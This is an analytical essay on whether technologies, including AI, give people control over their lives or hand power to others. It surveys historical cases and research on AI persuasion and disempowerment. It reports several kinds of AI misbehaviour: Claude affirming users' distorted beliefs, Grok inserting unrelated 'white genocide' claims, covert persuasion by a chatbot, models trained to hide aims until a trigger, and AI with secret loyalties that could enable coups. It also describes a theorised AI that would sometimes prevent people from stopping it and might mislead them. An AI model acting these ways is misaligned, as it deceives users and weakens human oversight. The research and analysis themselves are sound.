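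Ad blockers came closest to serving their users. Volunteers kept public lists of what to block, and anyone who disagreed with a list could copy it and change it. Publishers challenged ad blocking in German courts and lost. In 2019 Google, which sells more advertising than anyone else, announced new rules for extensions to its Chrome browser, including a limit on how many filters an extension could use at once. Google said the change would make Chrome faster and safer, and developers disagree about how much blocking it prevented. But the ad blocker uBlock Origin still works fully on Firefox, a rival browser that kept the older rules. The same tool with the same lists can do more for its users on Firefox than on Chrome because the browsers' owners made different decisions, which is a small but clear example of what the control thesis predicts.

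Spam filters fit the thesis less well. In the early days of spam, volunteers ran public blocklists, and people whose mail was blocked could dispute the criteria. Large email providers later switched to software trained on their private data, and they don't tell senders why a message failed to arrive. Small senders lost their chance to object, but ordinary users got much less spam. Email users as a group now have less say over filtering and are probably better off. *Agentic AI* leaves open whether users had to lose that say for filtering to improve.

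The law can require an agent to serve its user, though companies find ways around it. American investment advisers, including automated ones, have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests, but some automated advisers made money by putting clients' spare cash in accounts that paid below-market interest. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission proposed stricter rules on conflicts of interest in algorithms, then withdrew them in 2025 after the industry objected. The European Union requires very large platforms to offer at least one way of recommending content that doesn't rely on profiling users, but early audits found limited compliance.

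For AI agents, many of these decisions now concern the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to connect to outside services. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and gave it to an industry foundation in December 2025. Anyone can propose a change to the protocol or run their own software with it. But companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic hold the seats on the foundation's governing board, and groups that represent users have no formal standing. *Agentic AI* recommends giving these groups formal standing, letting outsiders audit what agents do, and creating a legal duty to users like the one investment advisers owe their clients. The paper's warning is a forecast based on four American and European cases. An open protocol could also make it easier for new companies to offer agents that serve users better.

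### Users who hand over their judgement

An assistant can leave its user with less control over her own life even if no platform interferes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't match her values.

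A transcript rarely shows what someone really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, with Claude itself rating the conversations. If a model confirms a user's delusion about a government plot, for instance, the conversation has severe potential to distort his beliefs, whether or not he acts on them.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
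|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against his or her own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | below 1% |

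Severe cases were rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

The distortion usually arose when Claude agreed with what the user already believed or claimed to know what somebody else was thinking, and Claude seldom invented it. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and regretted it at once. Most users in such conversations had asked for this kind of help, and they gave the conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average. A company that trains its models to win users' approval could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to.

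These figures are rough. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. The true number of users who came to harm is probably higher than the transcripts show, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice has little reason to return to the chat and say so. Nobody knows, though, how many of these users would have got equally bad advice from a friend.

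The definition also leaves out much of what control over one's life normally means. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values counts as empowered, even though he can't leave his cell. Sharma and colleagues measure the quality of people's judgement, whereas the control thesis is mostly about their options. People need both, because someone who misunderstands their options will get little use from them.

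This sort of harm can happen without anyone else gaining control. A man who follows Claude's script for a break-up may bitterly regret it, even though Anthropic did not want to end his relationship. Such cases are a problem for the control thesis unless the thesis counts losing control as a harm even when no one else gains it.

### Open and hidden persuasion

A company that runs a chatbot could also influence its users on purpose. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Most users would have noticed this, but a subtler attempt might be harder to spot.

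AI can change people's minds when they agree to a long conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, AI models and human persuaders each tried to persuade someone on a British policy question, in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. AI shifted opinion 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than the debaters did.

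The gap was wider when the aim was to raise money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers.

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were misleading them. However, the effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up five to ten months later.

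*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion that people had not asked for. The researchers built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could bring up the subject naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

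The researchers also treated one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot measure. The open conversation raised the vote for the promoted side by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion raised it by about 1 point, and the true effect could be zero. On Dahl's measure of power, M, the open conversation scored about 0.21 and the hidden campaign about 0.01.

Much of the hidden message never arrived. Four in ten people in that group never saw a mention of basic income, even after the researchers added economic news to the chatbot to create more openings. But exposure explains only part of the gap. On the full set of questions, hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations on average. Being in that group made people 51 percentage points more likely to receive at least one persuasive message, so the effect on those who received one because of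 it was about

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about something else is much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

These results suggest that a company would gain little by quietly changing what its chatbot tells people about a single policy. A more determined company could train a model to persuade or slant its answers on many subjects, but outsiders who regularly ask the chatbot the same questions would then be more likely to catch it. Open persuasion has far more effect, but users can refuse it by closing the window, and few seek it out. In one week of September 2026, only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude included a request for advice on how to vote.

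Hackenburg and colleagues describe how an AI company could gain power without hiding anything. If both sides in a campaign rely on the company's AI, it can influence the result by deciding which positions the AI will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a rich one, so it could either concentrate power or spread it.

### Measuring everyone's power

An assistant that serves its user faithfully can still leave other people with fewer options. If a manager's AI keeps reserving the best meeting rooms, her staff have to use whatever rooms are left. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated this problem in a simple grid world, where an assistant moves boxes to help one person while a bystander pursues her own goals. They measured how much each person's actions affected what happened next. If a box blocks the bystander,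 for example, she may end up in the same place whichever direction she tries.

In 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the kind of assistant, the bystander had less influence than she did with an assistant that acted at random. Nobody had told the assistant to get in her way. When it served both people, the bystander did better but the user did worse. The simulation used simple grids, which differ from real offices, so the percentages mean little outside it. But an assistant that helps one person could still reduce another's influence wherever people share something scarce.

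In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose an AI that would try to preserve the power of everyone it affects. They define power as a person's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. The AI doesn't need to know which of these goals the person actually has.

For each possible goal, let C be the probability that she reaches it, reduced a little for any delay. Her power is

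I = log₂ (the sum of C² over all her possible goals).

Ignoring delay, someone who can choose among four goals and is sure to reach whichever she picks has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If each attempt would succeed only half the time, the sum of C² is 4 × 0.25 = 1, so she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits, the same as a person with one certain option. Squaring C makes reliable options count for more than doubtful ones.

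The power of a whole group is

P = −log₂ (the sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people),

where ξ sets how strongly the total favours equality. If ξ is 1 and every option is certain, each person simply adds one divided by the number of her options. Take two people, Ana and Ben.

| | Ana's options | Ben's options | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 (2 bits) | 4 (2 bits) | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 | 1 |
| Unequal | 16 (4 bits) | 1 (0 bits) | 1/16 + 1 = 17/16 | about −0.09 |

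The unequal arrangement has more options in total and the same number of bits, yet it scores much lower. Ana's twelve extra options reduce the sum by only 3/16, while Ben's loss of three adds 3/4. Even if Ana had unlimited options, P could not rise above zero while Ben had only one.

Heitzig and Potham required the formula's total to rise whenever power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one, so its preference for equality is a moral assumption rather than a finding. They accept that some of their requirements may seem extreme.

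They also worked out how such an AI would behave in simple situations. It would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying an order that might be a mistake, and it would avoid offering so many choices that people got confused. It would usually let people pause it. But even though it was designed to protect people's power, it would probably stop them from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help. It might also mislead people about one another's plans if that helped them reach their goals.

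Heitzig and Potham did not examine people's power over one another, the kind of power that matters most to the control thesis. Suppose Ben drops from four options to one, either because a flood has cut off his road or because Ana has ordered him to stay at home. If Ana has the same number of options in both cases, P is the same too. A goal such as having Ben obey her could also count towards Ana's power, just as a goal of learning the piano could. The formula gives Ben's loss a great deal of weight, but it can't show whether anyone took his options away.

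### The power to harm others

More power for individuals can also be dangerous. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen argues that as people understand the world better, their technologies let ordinary individuals and small groups do more good and more harm. Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, but his attack did not threaten humanity as a whole. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted weapons that would kill nearly everyone, but failed to get them. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a person with a typical education cause a catastrophe, such as a deadly pandemic.

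A recipe for ruin would be dangerous even if very few people were willing to follow it. If one adult in ten million would, that would be over 500 of the world's more than five billion adults. AI that always obeys its user would not solve the problem, since it would obey these people too. Nielsen thinks the amount of power AI gives people matters more than whether it escapes their control.

A technology could give nearly everyone more control over their own lives and still do enormous harm, because the same ability that lets one person cure a disease lets another create one. This is a serious difficulty for the control thesis. The thesis can account for the harm, since an attacker who ends his victims' control over anything has the most extreme power over them. But it becomes much less useful as a guide. If one ability increases both people's control over their own lives and their power over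 others, distinguishing the two doesn't tell anyone in advance whether to welcome it.

Sceptics doubt that recipes for ruin exist. They want to see a detailed, plausible scenario before they worry, and some think science depends too much on slow experiments for AI to speed it up dramatically. Nielsen agrees that some bottlenecks would remain, but he points out that Admiral William Leahy, who knew a great deal about explosives, was certain the atomic bomb would never go off. He also thinks that people who can imagine a detailed scenario have good reason not to publish it. Leahy's mistake shows that a recipe for ruin is possible but not that it is likely, and withholding the scenarios makes Nielsen's claim very hard to test.

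Better defences could reduce the danger. Nielsen notes that a virus that devastates one population may not harm another that is already immune, so the harm depends largely on whether people are protected before the threat appears. He fears that some weapons would defeat any defence, in which case the only safe course would be not to develop the science behind them.

AI could also refuse to help people harm others. Heitzig and Potham expect that their AI would rarely give anyone the means to do so, because the victims' losses would weigh heavily in its calculations, but they have not proved this. Refusals work only if users can't remove them or switch to a model without them. Stopping every possible attacker would take far more control over others. A government would have to know what nearly everyone was doing, and it could use the same knowledge against protesters. Narrower rules need much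 less surveillance. A company that makes DNA to order can check each order for dangerous viruses while watching only its own customers, though such checks can only stop an attacker who needs to buy something.

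## AI that could replace the people whom rulers depend on

An AI assistant can help a woman argue with her employer or her government, but their need for her has usually been a stronger advantage. Owners need workers, and rulers need soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Even the early kings who took farmers' grain needed farmers to grow it. People who are needed can strike, desert, refuse to pay taxes or revolt, so owners and rulers often lose less by giving them some of what they want.

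In a podcast interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Rose Hadshar describes labour as something valuable that nobody can seize. A government can lock a worker up, but it can't take her skills and use them without her. If AI and robots could do all the work, a worker's labour would give her no leverage, however good her own AI assistant was.

Bargaining power depends on both being needed and being able to refuse. Cotton planters badly needed the people they enslaved, but those people gained almost nothing from being needed because they could not safely refuse to work. Surveillance mainly threatens people's ability to refuse, while automation threatens to make them less needed.

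### A strike before and after automation

Suppose a country produces $100 million worth of goods a day, and its workers demand a concession that would cost the owners $500 million in total. The workers have enough savings to strike for ten days. If the strike stops 80% of output, the owners lose $800 million, so giving in is cheaper. Years later, AI does most of the work and the same strike stops only 10% of output. The owners now lose $100 million and have no financial reason to agree.

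More generally, the owners do better by conceding if

d × s × Y > C,

where d is the length of the strike in days, s the share of output it stops, Y the value of a day's output and C the cost of the concession. Here the strike works only if s is above 500 ÷ (10 × 100) = 50%. As automation reduces s from 80% to 51%, the workers can still win. At 49% they lose, so they may not realise how much weaker they have become until a strike fails.

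AI assistants might help the strikers manage their money and hold out for twenty days. That would raise the owners' loss to $200 million, which is still far too little.

Workers' leverage depends on how much output they could stop, not on how many jobs they hold. A few hundred technicians who keep the power stations running might be able to stop nearly everything. But owners can afford to pay so few people very well, and the technicians may not use their position to help anyone else.

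### Coups that need very few people

Someone who wants to seize a country by force also needs some soldiers to take part and most of the others to stay out of it. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove the need for this cooperation, even in an established democracy. They are concerned with systems that outperform the best human experts at things like military strategy and weapons design, and they identify three risk factors.

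One risk is that AI systems could replace soldiers and officials and be loyal to a single leader. If ordered to fire on a crowd, a machine trained to obey the president might comply where a soldier might refuse. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought the machine. In one of the paper's scenarios, a government under military pressure hurries to deploy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first.

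AI could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could have a system built to serve him while appearing to serve everyone. If that system helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and one of them could eventually run part of a government or an army.

The remaining risk is that a few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves. They could then have the equivalent of millions of expert staff, none of whom would warn the public.

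Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims until a particular signal appears, so a secret loyalty is possible in principle. Those experiments don't show that such a loyalty could pass unnoticed through several generations of AI. In April 2025, Davidson and his co-authors wrote that all three risks depended on AI far more advanced than any that existed then, and two of them also require governments or armies to put such systems in important positions.

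They recommend that AI companies forbid their systems to help with coups, have outsiders check the systems for secret loyalties, and maintain security that even senior executives can't bypass. They also recommend that companies share their most capable systems with several independent groups. They advise governments to avoid putting all advanced AI development into one project, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and make sure no single person commands enough of it to take over.

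Power used to be spread out because so many people had to cooperate. These rules would spread it deliberately, but they can conflict with other protections. For example, using several suppliers makes it harder for one company to control an army, but, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed, it also lets a government replace a supplier that objects to how it uses AI. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. It still expects the safeguards to help, partly because some leaders might try to seize power only if they saw an easy opportunity.

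### Why elites made concessions

A government could also keep its constitution but stop doing much for its people. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explains why an elite might want this. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites accepted wider voting rights and paid for welfare partly because they feared riots, strikes and revolution, and partly because they needed healthy, educated workers. If machines could do the work and put down revolts, both reasons would disappear.

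Even a feudal lord depended on a steward, a clerk, a butcher and a blacksmith, and had obligations to the people around him. Carvalho imagines a rich family that owns a car factory. The family now sells the cars, spends the money on food and servants, and pays tax at several of these steps. With advanced AI, it could convert the factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its house. It would then buy and sell very little, so there would be few transactions to tax. A government could tax the family's land or robots instead, but only if it was still strong enough to collect from its richest residents.

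Carvalho thinks the leading companies would lose much of their market power if anyone could develop advanced AI at low cost. But even then, a society in which thousands of rich families each owned capable robots would have little need for everyone else's labour.

Carvalho thinks this outcome is unlikely but would be disastrous. To reduce the risk, he wants countries outside the United States to build their own AI and competition law to limit companies' control over the economy. He also suggests choosing some legislators by lot. He explains what elites might gain by abandoning other people, but some of them would presumably object on moral grounds. He expects those objections to weaken as the rich come to live more separately, which is plausible but hard to test in advance.

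### The comparison with oil states

Some writers call this danger the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that affects many countries rich in oil or minerals. Suppose a school place costs the government $10,000 and raises the pupil's lifetime tax payments by $30,000. Even a selfish ruler has a reason to fund it. If AI will do the pupil's future job, the school place brings in no extra tax, and the ruler can live on money from AI companies much as other rulers have lived on oil money.

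The evidence from oil states supports a weaker version of this argument. *Politics of the resource curse* (Ross) finds that oil seems to make authoritarian governments last longer, but that this effect emerged only after the 1970s. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner) suggests that the political curse may exist only in certain times and places. The United States and Canada industrialised with the help of natural resources and stayed democratic. *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?* (Torvik, 2009) contrasts Norway and Botswana, which succeeded, with Nigeria and Venezuela, which did not.

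Norway is the best-known counterexample. It has saved its oil profits in a public fund worth more than $300,000 per resident. Aytac and colleagues (2016) point out that nothing in the usual theory explains why Norway did not become like Saudi Arabia. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden stresses that Norway already had a stable democracy and an honest, capable civil service when it discovered oil. If that made the difference, the institutions a country has before AI makes it rich matter a great deal.

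But Norway still needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff the ministries and serve in the army. Its history shows that a democracy can share out a windfall, but it doesn't show that democracy would last if the state could run without its citizens.

Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, both dictatorships, each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers share the money when they face a serious threat of revolt, as Oman's did. Omanis therefore seem to have benefited more from being a threat to their ruler than from being useful to him. AI that could detect and suppress a revolt would weaken that protection too.

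### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose most of their influence even if nobody tried to take it. Voting and shopping give people some say over how society works. Kulveit and colleagues think people get even more influence from being needed to keep the economy, culture and the state running.

| | Why it has depended on people | What AI could change |
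|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do most of the work and spend the wages | Less income would go to workers, so businesses would have less reason to make what they want |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, and ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI systems could create and spread ideas that harm people |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials | Governments could live on taxes from AI companies and use machines to enforce their orders |

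Competition could push organizations to replace people with AI even if nobody wanted the result. Two banks might both prefer to have people decide who gets a loan. But if one cut its costs by handing the decisions to AI and started taking the other's customers, the other might do the same. They would then have the same market shares as before, but no staff who understand their loans.

Fixing one problem can also make another worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money to spend, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed them.

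Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while ordinary people's share falls from 60% to 12%. Their income doubles, from 60 to 120, but they have much less influence over what the economy produces. This relative disempowerment is a difficult case for the control thesis, because people could be healthier and richer than before. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities.

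All this is an argument from incentives rather than direct evidence, because no society has ever been able to do without most of its people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such scenarios also assume that AI will progress without interruption.

### When everyone loses control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control because AI disrupts the things they rely on, whether or not anyone or anything else gains it.

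For example, courts could receive so much fake evidence made with AI that judges could no longer tell what had happened. Honest people would find it harder to prove their cases. Forgers might benefit at first, but their forgeries would be of little use once judges stopped trusting documents.

Relying on a few similar AI models creates a different risk. By one estimate that Chin and colleagues cite, three companies had 88% of the market for language models that businesses access through software in late 2025. When thousands of people decide separately, their mistakes often differ and partly cancel out. If most banks or hospitals use similar models, they can all make the same mistake at once, and the AI companies may be as helpless as their customers.

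Nearly everyone can also gain control. Scientists discovered that chemicals called CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, governments banned them, and the layer has been slowly recovering. The ban restricted manufacturers, but it gave people some control over a danger that no country could have dealt with alone.

The total amount of control people have is therefore not fixed, and the control thesis doesn't account for a technology that leaves everyone with less. Its supporters could count the loss itself as a harm, as with the Claude users who regretted following its advice. But to keep the thesis from being true almost by definition, they would need a narrower definition of losing control than the one Chin and colleagues use, which includes even missing a train.

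### Can votes and ownership replace bargaining power?

In *All Watched Over* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, accepts that power may by default become concentrated in a few organisations or in AI itself. But he thinks people can choose otherwise, by giving up some efficiency to keep their independence and by insisting that nobody has a monopoly on advanced AI. He responds to the argument that market forces will make people hand control to AI by saying that "the economy is ultimately about what humans value".

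The first part of this has some historical support. Competing mill owners had reasons to work children for long hours, but Parliament restricted all of them at once, so none lost customers to a less scrupulous British rival. Similar rules for AI would be harder to enforce between countries, especially for weapons. The point about value is weaker. Markets respond to what people want only if those people have money, and an economy that served only ten billionaires would still be about what humans value.

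Voters could also protect themselves through the law. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, predicts that people will keep the right to vote and to regulate AI. They could ban AI from critical industries, let AI-run companies grow only if they had a good record, or redistribute the profits from automation.

A reader of the essay *Give AIs a stake in the future* objects that groups rarely keep political power after losing economic power, citing the European aristocracy. Pensioners are a partial exception. Most have stopped working, yet they vote in large numbers and politicians are afraid to upset them. Carvalho cites research showing that poverty among older Americans fell from 30% to 13% between 1967 and 2000, and that higher state pensions can explain the whole fall. Votes can therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners also have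 the support of younger workers, who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If almost nobody worked, there would be no such group to support everyone else.

Ownership might be a better substitute for wages. A family with shares in the companies that own the robots would receive part of the profits without striking for it. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) warns that democracies could become unstable if workers own little of the capital, and mentions Norway's fund as a way to spread the benefits. A state fund leaves people dependent on the government that manages it, while people who own shares themselves can sell or lose them. Either arrangement works only while courts and police will enforce ordinary people's claims against powerful people.

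### Jobs and pay so far

There is little evidence so far that AI has replaced people on a large scale. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes AI's economic effects as disappointing, apart from narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. But it relies on research from 2025, which doesn't cover what has happened since.

Workers' share of income has fallen in the United States, though how much seems to depend on the measure and the period. Carvalho cites research that found it was at its lowest level since the Great Depression, while Kulveit and colleagues describe it as remarkably stable, at around 60% for over a century.

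Whatever its size, the fall began before companies used much AI, and Carvalho blames it on weaker unions and factories moving to China. A further fall would therefore not by itself show that machines were replacing people.

A smaller share of national income doesn't necessarily mean lower pay for workers either. If national income rises from 100 to 150 while workers' share falls from 60% to 50%, their total pay rises from 60 to 75. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that workers' share in twelve industrialised economies was above the level at which wages would be highest, so technology that reduced it could raise wages. The estimate assumes competitive markets, and would be less reassuring if companies were using market power to gain at workers' expense.

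Employment and wage figures don't directly measure how much a strike would stop, or whether a government could manage without its officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse shortly before machines can do everything. If the model is right, wage figures would give people little warning. Their forecast is also hard to test, because one would expect wages to rise at first whether it is right or wrong.

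## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares all eight cases. Seven have a record, but nobody can yet check the forecasts about the eighth, AI that replaces people. The gains and losses listed are in things other than control, such as health, income and safety.

| Technology | Who used it, and on whom | Could those people refuse? | Who gained and who lost | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
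| Grain farming | Rulers taxed farmers' stored grain | Only if they could move away or live on other crops | Rulers gained. Early farmers were often less healthy than foragers, though rulers may not have been the cause | Farming from about 9000 BC, states thousands of years later |
| Cotton gin | Planters, on the people they enslaved | No | Planters and cloth buyers gained. Enslaved people and Native nations lost | 1793 to the 1860s |
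| Factory | Mill owners, on hired workers | They could change mills but rarely escape the rules | Owners and cloth buyers gained early and most workers later. Handloom weavers lost | 1780s to about 1850, with wider gains afterwards |
| Contraception and home electricity | Women, on their own lives. In India and China, officials, on men and women | Women on the pill could stop. People under quotas could not | Many women gained careers. Coerced patients lost children they wanted, and some died | From 1960, with coercion in India in 1975–77 and China from about 1980 to 2015 |
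| Printing and radio | Printers, on readers. Governments and extremists, on listeners | Readers and listeners often could. The targets of propaganda could not | Ports gained from print. Victims of religious war, German Jews and Rwandan Tutsi lost | 1450–1648, 1929–42 and 1994 |
| AI that watches and directs | Police and employers, on residents and workers | Seldom | Some employers and AI companies gained. Effects on the people watched are mixed or unmeasured | Since the 2010s, and in trucking since the 1980s |
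| AI assistants | Individuals, for themselves and sometimes against each other | Users could. Other people affected often could not | New support workers gained. Struggling business owners in Kenya lost | Since about 2020 |
| AI that replaces people | Owners and rulers, in place of workers, soldiers and officials | They could, but refusing would achieve little | Forecasts only | Mostly in the future |

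### The pattern and its exceptions

The people who fared worst could not refuse. They included enslaved field workers, men whom officials sterilised to meet a quota, and Tutsi families whose neighbours listened to RTLM. People generally did better when they used a technology in their own lives and could stop when they liked. But eight cases are too few for a tally to mean much, and historians study slavery and Nazi radio partly because the harm was so great.

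Comparisons are more useful when the technology stayed the same but control changed. German radio reduced the Nazi vote under one government and raised it under the next. A vasectomy that a man asks for affects his life very differently from one he needs to keep his job. Emancipation probably belongs with these examples, although the estimated gains include a value for freedom itself. The change in the law that let young American women get the pill without their parents' consent fits less well, because judging by Myers's dates, it hardly affected early marriage or motherhood.

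The evidence is also much better on power than on well-being, especially for grain farmers under early kings and Chinese residents whom police monitor with face recognition.

Some people were harmed without anyone taking control of their lives. Early farmers' health suffered long before there were states, and handloom weavers' pay was falling before most mills had power looms. Other people benefited from control they had no say in, such as the car owners who avoided a theft because of someone else's cameras. Foreigners who bought cheap Lancashire cloth benefited without any change in who controlled their lives.

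### Tanks and muskets

One rival explanation is that whether a technology frees people or helps to rule them depends on how cheap and simple it is. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, Orwell argued that ages in which the main weapon is costly or hard to make tend to be despotic, while a cheap and simple weapon gives ordinary people a chance. Muskets could come from almost anywhere, and rifles were cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence. By 1939 only five countries could wage war on a grand scale, and by 1945 only three. Orwell expected the atomic bomb to make revolt hopeless, because only three or four countries had the industry to build one.

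Mills and radio fit this rule fairly well. Costly looms gave mill owners a reason to enforce discipline, while work in potteries with simple tools stayed easygoing, and a government could take over a few transmitters more easily than thousands of presses. The cotton gin fits badly because it was so simple that planters copied it despite the patent, yet its simplicity did nothing for the enslaved people who grew the cotton. A cheap tool helps only those who are free to own it and keep what they make with it. Orwell could reply that weapons differ from other tools because people can use them to win that freedom, but slaveholders also tried to keep guns away from the people they enslaved, however cheap the guns were.

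Railways were expensive to build everywhere. In both Russia and the United States, the high cost concentrated power, but in different hands and for different purposes. Cosmos Institute's *Autonomy or Empire* contrasts the Russian state, which ran lines out from St Petersburg and Moscow to move troops and bind the provinces to the capital, with the subsidised private companies that built westward in the United States. Some of those companies came to determine whether whole regions prospered.

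Orwell also saw a danger in cheap weapons. He wrote that an atomic bomb as easy to make as an alarm clock might have ended the police state, but might also "have plunged us back into barbarism". Nielsen has much the same worry about recipes for ruin.

In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), Mumford classified technologies by who directs the work rather than by what the equipment costs. In democratic technics, a craftsman or farmer stays in charge, even when he uses machines. Authoritarian technics began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organised thousands of people into armies of labourers, soldiers and officials. These "human machines" were powerful, but the people in them sometimes disobeyed. Mumford thought automation had removed that weakness. Forethought now has a similar fear about AI soldiers and officials.

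Mumford largely agrees with the control thesis, but he raises a problem for it. He thought the modern system kept its hold on people through a "magnificent bribe", offering nearly everyone food, transport, medical care and education on condition that they wanted only what it supplied. He accepted that these goods were real. If he was right, people can lose control over their lives while becoming healthier and richer, perhaps for generations, and by every measure of well-being in the table that would be a success. Mumford would still call it a harm, but that is a moral judgement about freedom. He also offered no measurements, and described his essay as a warning rather than a prediction.

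The political theorist Langdon Winner argued that some technologies favour a particular kind of politics. He thought nuclear power needs central management and tight security because it is large, complex and dangerous, while solar power can be small and local. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, agrees that technologies can lean one way or the other, but thinks design and law can reverse the tendency. Soviet dissidents used copying machines to spread forbidden writing, but a manufacturer can make a copier leave marks that identify the machine. A government could also run solar power centrally. Even a small change in design can shift control, as when China removed the string from IUDs and so took the decision away from the woman.

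### Are language models tanks?

When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Stanley thought it looked like one of Orwell's tanks, because only a few giant companies could build anything similar. By August 2025 he was less sure. He suggested watching whether training a model remains big science, whether people can run good models on their own computers, and whether open models thrive.

Training the best models has become even more like big science. *Autonomy or Empire* describes computing clusters that cost billions of dollars. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation, had about 946 megawatts of computing equipment. Adapting a finished model costs far less, and universities, small companies and hobbyists can do it.

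Whether a model run at home is enough depends on what someone needs it for. Small models can do useful work on a laptop, where no company can read the conversation or cut off the user. But the strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, run on computers that their users don't control, and the leading laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released.

Open models are doing better than Stanley's first impression would have suggested. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and are some months behind the leading models. American users who want independence from American companies therefore end up relying on Chinese ones. The Chinese companies could stop publishing new models, but they could not take back the copies people already have.

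Language models therefore resemble tanks while companies are building them, but are more like muskets once someone has published them. A lag of some months behind the best models hardly matters to a tenant who wants to understand her lease. It could matter a lot if her landlord's agent is negotiating against hers, or if a small company is defending itself against hackers with a better model. Orwell's rule has the same limit, since he said a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

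### Institutions and the direction of invention

In their book *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson argue that who gains from a technology depends on who has the power to decide how to develop it and how to share the proceeds. According to MIT's summary, better farming in medieval Europe made the nobility rich enough to build cathedrals while peasants stayed close to starvation. Acemoglu and Johnson think societies can also choose what sort of technology to develop, such as AI that gives people new tasks instead of replacing them.

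The kind of technology people invent matters, but the table suggests that the law matters more. The cotton gin and Britain's spinning machines both raised demand for labour at other stages of production, but only the British weavers could bargain for higher pay. The law doesn't explain everything, though, because a mechanical cotton picker would have changed planters' need for labour even if the law had stayed the same.

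The institutions that matter most in these cases are largely rules about who may control whom, such as slavery, the ban on unions and the right to vote. To that extent, *Power and Progress* supports the control thesis by explaining where control comes from.

Its account of history and its remedy are both open to criticism. According to MIT's summary, working people's incomes stagnated during the first hundred years of English industrialisation, but Crafts finds that real earnings rose slowly despite rapid population growth. Even that slow rise is more than one would expect if a narrow elite had captured all the gains.

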